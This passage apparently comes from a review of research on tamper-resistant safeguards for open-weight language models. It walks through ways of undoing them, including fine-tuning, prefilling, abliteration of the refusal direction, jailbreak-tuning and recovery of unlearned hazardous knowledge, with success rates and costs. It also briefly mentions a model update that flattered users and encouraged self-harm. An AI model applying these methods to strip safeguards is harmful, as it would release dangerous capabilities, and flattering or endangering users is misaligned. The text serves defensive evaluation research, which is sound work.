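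Fine-tuning on unrelated material tests whether the defenses remove information or only hide it. Harmless examples can't teach a model how to answer harmful questions, so if the ability comes back after training on them, the model must have kept it. The ability came back with both TAR and RepNoise. The attack on TAR used biology text covering knowledge that the defense was supposed to leave intact. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could mitigate one of the two harmless-data attacks, in which the model learns to take on an obedient persona. Qi and colleagues got a different result, possibly because of the length of their training, which was 25 passes over 100 such examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes RepNoise as aimed at eliminating usable information about harmful tasks, though it mentions several notable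 limitations.

### Whether the attacks were in scope

The objections available to the developers of circuit breakers do not apply here. The attacker has the access the defenders assumed and uses the method they set out to stop. In the shuffling test, the attacker also uses the defenders' own code, data, model and learning rates. Neither threat model restricts the order in which an attacker reads the training data, and a defense that relied on such a restriction would not be credible.

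The limits that Rosati and colleagues disclosed don't cover this test either. They warned about higher learning rates, more data and unfamiliar harmful questions, but the shuffled runs used the same learning rates, amounts of data and questions. By the strict rule from Carlini and colleagues, this is a break. It is less clear whether the result with harmless training data is also a break. Rosati and colleagues' main claim concerned harmful data resembling what the defense had seen, but they also reported that RepNoise could mitigate some fine-tuning on harmless data. The recovery after 100 harmless examples counts against that report and, more seriously, against their explanation of why RepNoise works.

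Tamirisa and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule in their own tests of TAR, so an attack with a new schedule is clearly the kind they had in mind. Whether the number of steps also fits is less clear. Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for 1,000 steps, which is a fifth of the number the paper claimed TAR could resist when they tested it, but twice the example budget in the later version. A reader who knows only the later version could fairly call these attacks too long, but they were well within the original claim.

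The chat-format result is the hardest to classify because TAR's threat model excludes jailbreaks through prompts. But a chat format is the ordinary way to use a chat model, and nobody designed it to get around the safeguard. The test shows a fault in the measurement, since the low score before any attack was the evidence that the safeguard had worked.

### What the defenders could answer

Qi and colleagues accept that the methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. RepNoise seems to add little difficulty, since the attacker needs at most a few repeated runs with the original code and apparently no repeats with the standard training program. TAR adds more, because the undefended model answers the biosecurity questions without any attack, while the defended one needs a training run, which Qi and colleagues carried out on four high-end graphics processors.

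Qi and colleagues estimate that the original RepNoise attacks took between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and that their own attacks with harmless data took a similar amount. Of the prompt attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured, the one that used the least compute needed about 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs per request to succeed on half the requests, on a somewhat smaller model. The shortest fine-tuning run therefore uses roughly as much compute as 400 prompt attacks, but afterwards the attacker can ask any number of questions and give the model to other people. Both estimates are approximate, but they suggest that fine-tuning would remain practical even if a defense multiplied the compute it needs by five.

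The argument that a defense is adequate if breaking it takes more resources than an attacker has would be easier to assess if defenders specified the attacker's budget, just as safes are rated by how long they resist a break-in. Rosati and colleagues refer to the attacker's budget without giving a figure. Tamirisa and colleagues give one, so outsiders could check their claim.

Another possible reply is that critics should test the latest version, but fine-tuning also restored the knowledge in TAR's second model. The TAR team released that model after Qi and colleagues had finished evaluating the first, explaining that the text meant to preserve the model's other abilities had contained a lot of biology, which made the unlearning less effective. At the team's request, Qi and colleagues used the second model for their main results, including all the TAR fine-tuning results in the table. The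 update fixed the chat-format problem.

The second model was also worse at harmless tasks. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often answered with nonsense. They scored how improbable the answers were under another language model, and the score was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 74.4% without the defense to 4.8% with it, and the pass rate on programming tasks fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model also complied with more harmful requests, 32.2% on one benchmark, up from 22.2% without the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a loss of about 13 points on general knowledge in the biosecurity version, close to the 11 that Qi and colleagues measured. The general-knowledge test only compares the probabilities of four letters, so a model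 can do well on it and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

The strongest objection is that nobody can test every way of fine-tuning a model. Learning rates, schedules, optimizers, datasets and numbers of steps can be combined in endless ways, so some combination will eventually defeat any broad claim of robustness. Qi and colleagues agree that there are too many combinations to test, but their attacks didn't require a large search. They needed five seeds, a standard training program, and one new schedule suggested by the way the defense fails.

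Tamirisa and colleagues reported the average over all attacks, which can hide the few that succeed. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the original 28 attacks were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which both teams found could get past the safeguard. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing, and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%. That looks like a successful defense, but any attacker who had read the paper would use one of the two that worked.

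The two sides seem to have been on good terms. Qi and colleagues checked their reimplementations with both teams and thank Rosati, Tamirisa and two other TAR authors for their comments. The later version of the TAR paper thanks five members of the Qi team, and Rosati and colleagues thank Qi and Wei. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses, and report that they patched particular ones. Such patches help against attacks the defender already knows, but an attacker can still look for a setting that the simulated attacks left out, as Qi and colleagues did.

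### Searching for the best attack

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) automates the search through the large number of possible attack settings. The benchmark covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. For each combination of model and attack, a program tries 40 sets of settings, using earlier results to choose the next ones. That makes 360 trials per model and more than 7,500 in total. The attacks include fine-tuning on harmful data, LoRA, fine-tuning on harmless data, an embedding attack, and several kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model on harmful examples that contain a jailbreak.

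The attacker in this benchmark wants a model that is harmful but still capable. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers are. The search keeps the setting with the highest harmfulness score among those that reduce the model's result on a hard knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can favor attacks that ruin the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test and still counted as highly harmful. The limit also benefits defenders, because it stops evaluators from counting a broken model as a successful attack.

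Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives, which sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. The embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so attacks on the weights are a more serious test for a downloaded model of that size. In smaller trials of 30 settings, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness of 0.93, which suggests that larger models are no safer.

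Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defense, among them TAR and circuit breakers. TAR did best, with a worst harmfulness score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. It also lowered the knowledge test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Since the harmfulness score rewards specific and convincing answers, some of TAR's advantage may come from the model being less capable. An attacker who broke it within the 10% rule could also end up with a much weaker model than if they had started from the undefended Llama.

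Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three base models, using each method's default settings. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four of the other methods changed the score by at most 0.04 on the two models that already had safety training.

These results don't settle the dispute about TAR's main claim, because the benchmark measures whether models refuse harmful requests, while TAR's strongest published results concern knowledge that models were trained to forget. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported only a modest gain for refusals. The evidence against the knowledge claim still comes mainly from Qi and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues' list of defenses does not include RepNoise.

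They also ran a weaker attack, because the designers of several defenses had weaker attackers in mind. It allowed at most 64 training steps, the length of the attacks that TAR simulates, and only 2% of the training data was harmful. They tuned the settings of two defenses against this attack, then searched again for the best attack on the tuned defenses. Booster reduced the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR reduced it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. No settings of either defense brought the score below 0.82 against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes the same pattern across several defenses of this type, which give less protection as the share of harmful data rises. Someone who has downloaded a model chooses that share and can make it 100%. The weaker attack looks more like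 a customer fine-tuning a model on mostly ordinary data with a few harmful examples, and these figures give some support to a defense that claims to stop only that.

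## Prefilled answers and removal of the refusal direction

An attacker who has a model's weights can attack it without any further training, by prefilling or abliteration. Prefilling means writing the opening words of the model's answer so that it continues from them, and abliteration means removing the internal direction associated with refusing. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried both on TAR and on SEAM, a newer defense meant to ruin a model when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. They argue that both attacks fall within the threat model of such defenses, but the papers that introduced the defenses only partly support this claim.

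### Why an agreeable opening works

Because each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

Refusal training could make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering either factor. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that it mostly lowers the first. Xiangyu Qi, the first author, later led the re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR. The argument rests on comparing a safety-trained model with the base model it came from. At each position in an answer, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token are:

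KL = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. On harmful answers, it is large for the first few tokens and small afterwards, a pattern known as shallow safety alignment. When an attacker writes the opening of the answer, the model's probability of producing that opening no longer matters, and its probability of producing the rest, given the opening, is close to what it was before safety training.

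Qi, Panda and colleagues trace two other attacks to the same weakness: GCG, which is designed to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, and sampling many answers with more randomness, which works because the model eventually fails to begin with a refusal. When they extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer, the model resisted all three attacks better. Circuit breakers also fit this explanation, since they react to harmful content at any point in an answer and kept the success rate of prefilling below 5% in tests by Zou and colleagues.

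Some later methods try to spread out the effect of safety training or move it. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes SEA, which acts while the model is running. Its effect was spread evenly over the answer, and after an agreeable prefilled opening, the first word the model added tended to be "However". *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. In its method, the model writes a short assessment of the request and then a decision, and the divergence peaks around the decision. This may not help much against prefilling, since an attacker who can write the opening could presumably write a favorable decision too.

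### Which products allow prefilling

Anyone running an open-weight model can prefill its answer, because they control the text the model continues. On a closed service, the developer decides whether to allow this.

Anthropic used to let customers prefill Claude's answers. Its 2025 documentation page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, called prefilling a "unique ability" of Claude users and recommended it for skipping introductions, forcing a data format and keeping a role-play character consistent. Anthropic did not support prefilling in extended thinking, the mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that attackers could exploit the prefilling interface.

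Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from newer models. According to its *Prompting best practices*, requests that end with a partly written answer return an error from the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview onwards. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives the same rule for those models. Anthropic's explanation is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It does not cite security as a reason, although it says that prefilling was once used to steer around unnecessary refusals and that Claude now refuses more appropriately.

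Anthropic's earlier models still accept prefilled answers, and one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, is among its current models. Customers of the newer models can still write the model's side of earlier turns, so they have lost only the ability to write the start of the new answer.

Any customer may therefore be able to use a prefilling attack on one Claude model while nobody outside Anthropic can use it on the next, even if the next model is no better at resisting it. If a defense is meant for open-weight models, attackers can always use prefilling.

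### Abliteration

Abliteration requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It relies on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal representations. Each layer turns a request into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for harmful requests are, on average, shifted in one direction from those for harmless requests. The attacker estimates this direction from the difference between the two averages, then edits the weights so that part of the model no longer uses it.

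The attacker needs sample requests (Kuo and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless ones) but no harmful answers, and never calculates how the weights should change to reduce an error. The edit is permanent but adds no knowledge, so it works only if the model could already have answered and refusal training prevented it from doing so.

### How SEAM sets its trap

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that they fail. SEAM, by contrast, lets the attacker's training run but makes it damage the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train the model to minimize

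L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd

with α set to 1 and β to 0.01. The trap is in L_sd, the cosine similarity of two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights increases an error fastest. Call the gradient for harmful answers g_a and the one for ordinary text g_b. An attacker's training step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_a, which changes the error on ordinary text by approximately

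−η·|g_a|·|g_b|·cos(g_a, g_b)

Minimizing L_sd pushes the cosine below zero, which makes this change positive. Each step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else.

The other two terms support the trap. L_ul raises the model's error on harmful answers before release, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of random guessing. The exact gradient of L_sd requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

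SEAM was tested mainly on Llama-2-7B. In one test, the attacker fine-tuned the model on categories of harm that had been left out of the defense's training, at five learning rates. Before the attack, the harmfulness scores were 5.0% for the undefended model and 3.8% for the defended one.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
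| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The defended model averaged 50.9% on the general tests before the attack, so the strongest attack roughly halved that score. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. By that rule, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded, although they present the test as a success for SEAM.

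The trap works only on an attacker who follows the gradient g_a. Prefilling changes no weights, and abliteration changes them without using a gradient, so the loss penalizes neither.

### The results without fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM and TAR versions of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, then attacked them by prefilling every answer with the same stock opening, by abliteration, and by both together. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three public sets of harmful requests, as scored by HarmBench's automated judge.

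| Requests | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave little protection against abliteration, and the model did not destroy itself. After a single edit chosen in advance, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, about as small a loss as the undefended model's (68.0% to 67.0%), so an attacker can keep a capable model.

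TAR resisted much better on these figures, but it substantially degraded the model even before any attack. The TAR model scored 47.4% on the same knowledge test, about 20 points below the undefended model, and complied with 29% of plain HarmBench requests, against 7% for the undefended model. TAR was also less resistant elsewhere, with abliteration succeeding on 76% of BeaverTails requests for a small Gemma model.

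The prefilling attack succeeded on only 11% of HarmBench requests against the undefended 8-billion-parameter model, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 84.9% on the slightly older Llama-3-8B. The newer model may resist better, or one stock opening may suit few requests. Kuo and colleagues say that optimizing the opening could raise the rate, so their figures are better read as a minimum. The same opening worked better on some smaller models, raising the attack success rate on the SEAM version of a Qwen model from 1% to 34%.

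### Scoring the best of 96 edits

The abliteration figures combine results from many altered versions of a model, because the effect depends heavily on which layer the attacker edits and how strongly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Kuo and colleagues tried all 32 layers at three strengths, which makes 96 versions, and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. They also measured attacks that try fewer versions, chosen either at random or by their success on a separate set of requests. The next table shows the ASR of these attacks in percent.

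| Versions tried per request | SEAM, BeaverTails | TAR, BeaverTails | SEAM, AdvBench | TAR, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at random | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 1, chosen beforehand | 58 | 6 | 84 | 30 |
| 10, chosen beforehand | 70 | 15 | 96 | 52 |
| All 96 | 73 | 26 | 96 | 68 |

For SEAM, the scoring makes little difference, because one well-chosen edit achieves most of the attack's success and an attacker could use a single altered model. For TAR on BeaverTails, the best single edit reached 6%, compared with 5% for plain requests with no attack. Nearly all of the increase from 5% to 26% came from having more versions of the model to choose from.

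Some of it may also come from judging errors, which add up over many tries. With 96 answers per request, independent errors on 0.3% of harmless answers would flag about 25% of requests. Kuo and colleagues report no hand check of the verdicts. An attacker who owns the model can run all 96 versions, so best-of-96 is a fair measure of what such a person might obtain, but not of how badly one edit damages TAR's safeguards.

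Other figures in the same paper make TAR look much weaker. For the full search, the main results give 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the budget comparison gives 68% and 77%. For HarmBench, 77% is more believable than 33%, because five randomly chosen versions already reached 52%. On a separate set of BeaverTails questions with a different judge, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time rather than 26%, and against the undefended model 99% of the time. TAR beats SEAM in most of these comparisons, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

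### Whether the attacks were in scope

Kuo and colleagues write that abliteration and prefilling "lie within the open-weight threat model" that recent fine-tuning safeguards target. They add that attackers are likely to try these less resource-intensive methods before fine-tuning. Elsewhere they say the same safeguards assume that harmful behavior must come from fine-tuning, which is a much narrower threat model.

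The TAR paper gives grounds both for counting abliteration among the attacks it covers and for excluding it. Tamirisa and colleagues let the attacker modify the weights directly, as abliteration does, and abliteration needs far less computation than they allow. But in the same passage they restrict the work "solely" to fine-tuning and exclude input-space jailbreaks, meaning attacks through the prompt, and abliteration is neither. Kuo and colleagues add some confusion by calling abliteration an inference-time attack, which suggests a change to a running model, although the version they ran permanently rewrites the weights.

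Abliteration is most reasonably read as falling within the attacker's stated powers but outside what Tamirisa and colleagues tested. The result counts against calling the method tamper-resistant in general, but it contradicts none of their measurements. Prefilling is easier to classify because it works through the text that the model continues and leaves the weights alone, so their exclusion of input-space attacks covers it. They did not apply that exclusion entirely consistently, though, because they measured the safety of refusals by how often jailbreak prompts, which are also input-space attacks, succeeded after fine-tuning.

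SEAM's threat model is narrower. Wang and colleagues define the attack as fine-tuning on pairs of harmful questions and answers, with white-box access that lets the attacker choose the best learning rate and optimizer. Under the strict rule from Carlini and colleagues, neither abliteration nor prefilling breaks a claim limited to that attack. But the abstract and introduction describe resilience to "misalignment attempts" in general. The limitations section leaves attacks designed to avoid the self-destruction to future work, but its example is an attacker who still optimizes for harmful tasks.

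Restricting the claim to fine-tuning makes sense for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model it keeps on its own computers, because those customers can't remove the model's refusal direction. If anyone can download the weights, the restriction makes little sense because an attacker can choose an easier method.

### What the retrained defenses can show

Unlike Qi and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues trained the defended models themselves, so some of the weakness might come from their training. They used the same conversation data for both defenses because the original TAR training had used it. The original SEAM model was trained for 500 steps on other data, and the new version for 2,000. The simulated attacks in their TAR training lasted 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in TAR's weapons-knowledge version. They chose the shorter attacks to balance refusals of harmless requests against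 compliance with harmful ones.

The copies seem to have been worse than the originals. The 29% compliance with plain HarmBench requests is poor for a defense meant to preserve refusals. Separately, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned several defended models on data that was 10% harmful. The ASR was 76.6% with no defense, and TAR lowered it most, by 26 points, so the SEAM model still answered at least half of the requests. Wang and colleagues had used 20% harmful data and reported a harmfulness score of 9.5% with SEAM, against 76.6% without it. The tests differ in data, length and scoring, so the gap could also mean that SEAM fails against a longer attack. Either way, the retrained model lacked much of the resistance the original paper had reported.

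This affects the two defenses differently. SEAM's loss gives no reason to expect resistance to an edit that doesn't use gradients, so abliteration would probably break the original model's defense too. The high rates are consistent with this. TAR trains against whatever attacks its developers simulate, and longer simulations might have made its results better or worse.

The study also tests only refusals, not TAR's stronger claims about weapons-related knowledge. Abliteration might do little to a model that gives wrong or garbled answers instead of refusing, because such a model may have no refusal direction to remove.

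### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose a defense called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates the attack during training, but the simulated attack is abliteration. The developer finds the layer whose edit most improves the model's harmful answers and makes a copy of the model with that edit. The developer then calculates a weight change that would make the copy's harmful answers worse and applies it to the original model. A second term trains the original to refuse. On a small Gemma model, ART took only 200 steps and could be added to another defense. The table gives percentages without and with ART.

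| Starting model | ASR, abliteration | ASR, abliteration and prefilling | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 → 49 | 96 → 67 | 0 → 11 |
| SEAM | 80 → 64 | 76 → 68 | 3 → 9 |
| TAR | 76 → 55 | 66 → 56 | 13.5 → 5 |

Kuo and colleagues call the drawback modest, but a model that refuses one in nine harmless instructions would annoy most users. ART reduces abliteration's success most when the model has no other defense, and about half or more of the requests still succeed in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% and left fine-tuning as effective as before. Adding ART to TAR cut the success rate of abliteration from 83% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from about 50% to 43%.

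They present ART as a first step and did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and adapts the edit. They argue that a safeguard which suppresses refusals without removing the underlying knowledge will stay open to simple attacks, and that developers should test open-weight models with such attacks as well as with fine-tuning. Abliteration is easy to include in these tests because it takes a few hundred sample requests and no training run.

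## Closed service or open weights as the setting that counts

Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights, so nobody can use it on a model they reach only through a website. It can therefore break a defense on a downloaded model but be irrelevant to a chatbot that runs on the same weights. Researchers who publish a defense usually don't decide how companies will release the models that use it, so the threat model in their paper only partly settles which attacks count.

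### One attack in four settings

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on safeguards by what the attacker changes: the input, the weights, or the internal values of the running model. The table applies the same idea to four common ways of offering a model.

| What the attacker does | Chat product | API | API with fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
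| Writes jailbreaks, in one message or several | Yes, until the developer bans the account | Yes, for a fee and under monitoring | Yes, for a fee and under monitoring | Yes, without limit |
| Writes the opening of the answer (prefilling) | No | On some models | On some models | Yes |
| Uses the weights to optimize a text prompt | Only on another model, hoping the prompt also works here | Only on another model | Only on another model | Yes |
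| Fine-tunes the model | No | No | Yes, on the developer's computers and with data the developer can inspect | Yes, with any data and settings |
| Edits the input embeddings | No | No | No | Yes |
| Edits weights or internal values directly, as in abliteration | No | No | No | Yes |
| Switches off separate input and output filters | No | No | No | Yes |

Text jailbreaks are possible in every setting, although the attacker's budget varies. The developer of a closed service can also withdraw a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

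Dombrowski and colleagues write that only open-weight models face changes to their weights. The third column is an exception that matters a great deal for unlearning, a defense that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of making the model refuse to share it.

### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the multiple-choice questions that the TAR team later used to measure hazardous knowledge, together with an unlearning method now known as RMU. (The first author, Nathaniel Li, also led the Scale AI study of human red-teamers.) The training minimizes

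L = E‖M_new(x_f) − (M_old(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α·E‖M_new(x_r) − M_old(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is hazardous text, such as papers on dangerous biology, and x_r is ordinary text from Wikipedia. M_old and M_new are the internal values of the original and retrained models at one layer. The first term pushes the values for hazardous text away from the original ones in direction h, and c controls how far. The second term keeps the values for ordinary text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

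The first version of the method, called CUT, set h to the difference between the model's activations when a prompt calls it a novice at a topic and when a prompt calls it an expert. Outside researchers soon pointed out a simpler form, and RMU now pushes the activations for hazardous text toward a random vector. Some of the same researchers later developed circuit breakers, which work in a similar way.

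On the open-weight chat model Zephyr-7B, the first version cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, the level of random guessing. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points, but the method was less precise on subjects close to those it targeted. Accuracy on that test's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

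### What the WMDP paper claimed

Li and colleagues wrote mainly about closed models. In their plan, the provider unlearns hazardous knowledge before offering the model to customers, and the attacker sees only the model's outputs and the scores for possible next words. They said the plan also covered fine-tuning through an API, because the provider could apply unlearning after a customer's training and before anyone used the fine-tuned model.

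"The WMDP Benchmark", the paper that introduced the unlearning method RMU, does not claim that RMU protects open-weight models. In the paper's own test, a Mistral model that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge regained the lost accuracy after fine-tuning on cybersecurity text. The paper concludes that RMU does not stop people from restoring the knowledge in a downloaded model. Anyone who reports that result as a break of RMU is therefore repeating a limitation the paper had disclosed.

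Other statements in the paper are harder to confine to closed models. Li and colleagues claim that unlearning has an advantage over refusal training because an unlearned model will lack the dangerous knowledge even if someone jailbreaks it. They trained a probe to pick out the right answers from the unlearned model's internal values. It did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the method doesn't merely hide the information. They also ran the GCG attack on one biology request and one cybersecurity request. GCG jailbroke the original 34-billion-parameter model within 50 steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one graphics processor.

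A claim that a defense has removed harmful information from a model is about the model's weights, which are the same on a company's server as on a stranger's laptop. Attacks that need the weights can therefore test this claim even if no customer could carry them out. Fabien Roger, who had criticized the hype around circuit breakers, expected most of the harmful information to remain because the method changed only 3 of the model's 32 layers.

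### Recovering the knowledge

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They acknowledge that RMU assumed attackers had only black-box access and that their own attacks assume more. For comparison, they trained two other versions of the model on the same topics, one with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and one with DPO, a common form of safety training, which they used to teach refusals. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

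| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing one direction per layer from the internal values | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimized text prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
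| Reading answers off the internal values | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

The harmless examples came from text that unlearning is supposed to leave alone, such as general biology. As with TAR and RepNoise, recovery after so little harmless training means the knowledge had survived in the weights. For RMU, Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge by deleting 0.9% of the weights, which leads to the same conclusion because deletion can't add information.

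Łucki and colleagues removed directions from the unlearned model's internal values, much as abliteration does, but they found those directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original. An attacker who has the original doesn't need to attack the unlearned copy. In response, Łucki and colleagues describe a variant that uses a fine-tuned copy of the unlearned model in place of the original. This seems feasible, since fine-tuning restores most of the unlearned knowledge.

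The text prefix matters most for a closed service because a customer could type it. After GCG failed against RMU, Łucki and colleagues modified it and optimized a single prefix on six questions. That prefix raised accuracy across the whole biology set. They warn that the noise RMU adds inside the model interferes with ordinary GCG, so a failed GCG run can make such a defense look stronger than it is. An attacker still needs the weights to find the prefix, so a closed model would be exposed only if a prefix from another model also worked on it.

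A model can also answer these questions accurately without giving useful help. RMU makes the model write gibberish when it recognizes a hazardous topic. Some prefixes restored normal conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that scored best on the questions did not always restore conversation. The evidence that the information survived is therefore stronger than the evidence that a prefix makes it usable.

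### Telling hidden facts from deleted ones

Fine-tuning on hazardous text leaves an ambiguity, because the training may have taught the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. The Roger in question is the same Fabien Roger. They start from a strict definition. Suppose Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if the mutual information between them is zero:

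I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger use the founding year of the World Health Organization as an example. If the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had really lost the fact should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so they estimate it as follows.

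1. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. They split the facts at random into a set T, which the attacker gets, and a set V, which the attacker doesn't get.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. They test it on V.

Training on T can't teach the model the answers in V, so if accuracy on V rises, the training must have undone whatever was hiding those answers. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on V after this training divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training.

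They tested RMU and two other methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept general performance within 5% of the original. Stronger unlearning often failed to prevent recovery even when it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues released.

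Guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right, so a model that had lost all the information would still have a recovery rate of about 42% if the original model scored 60% on V. A rate of 88% therefore means that most but not necessarily all of the information survived. Deeb and Roger also report the best result across several learning rates and stages of training, which may slightly overstate the attack's success, though an attacker with the weights could make the same choice.

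The results were different for facts that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model themselves, the birth years of invented people. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to the floor if the model knew nearly all the dates beforehand. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, studies that teach a model artificial facts and then remove them will overestimate how well unlearning works on facts from its original training.

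A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the information is gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and training on T might then not uncover V. The test therefore gives much stronger evidence when a method fails than when it passes.

### A tripwire instead of a deletion

Before either study appeared, an author of the WMDP paper gave a similar account of RMU in the online exchange about circuit breakers. The author confirmed that RMU was meant to remove knowledge and said the team had searched for weaknesses for a month after publication and found none. But the author had come to see RMU as closer to circuit breaking, which puts an "internal tripwire" around a concept, and as doing only a little unlearning. RMU destroys some information that the model needs to use the knowledge, but that information can be recovered. The author was unsure whether deletion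 or a tripwire would be the better defense.

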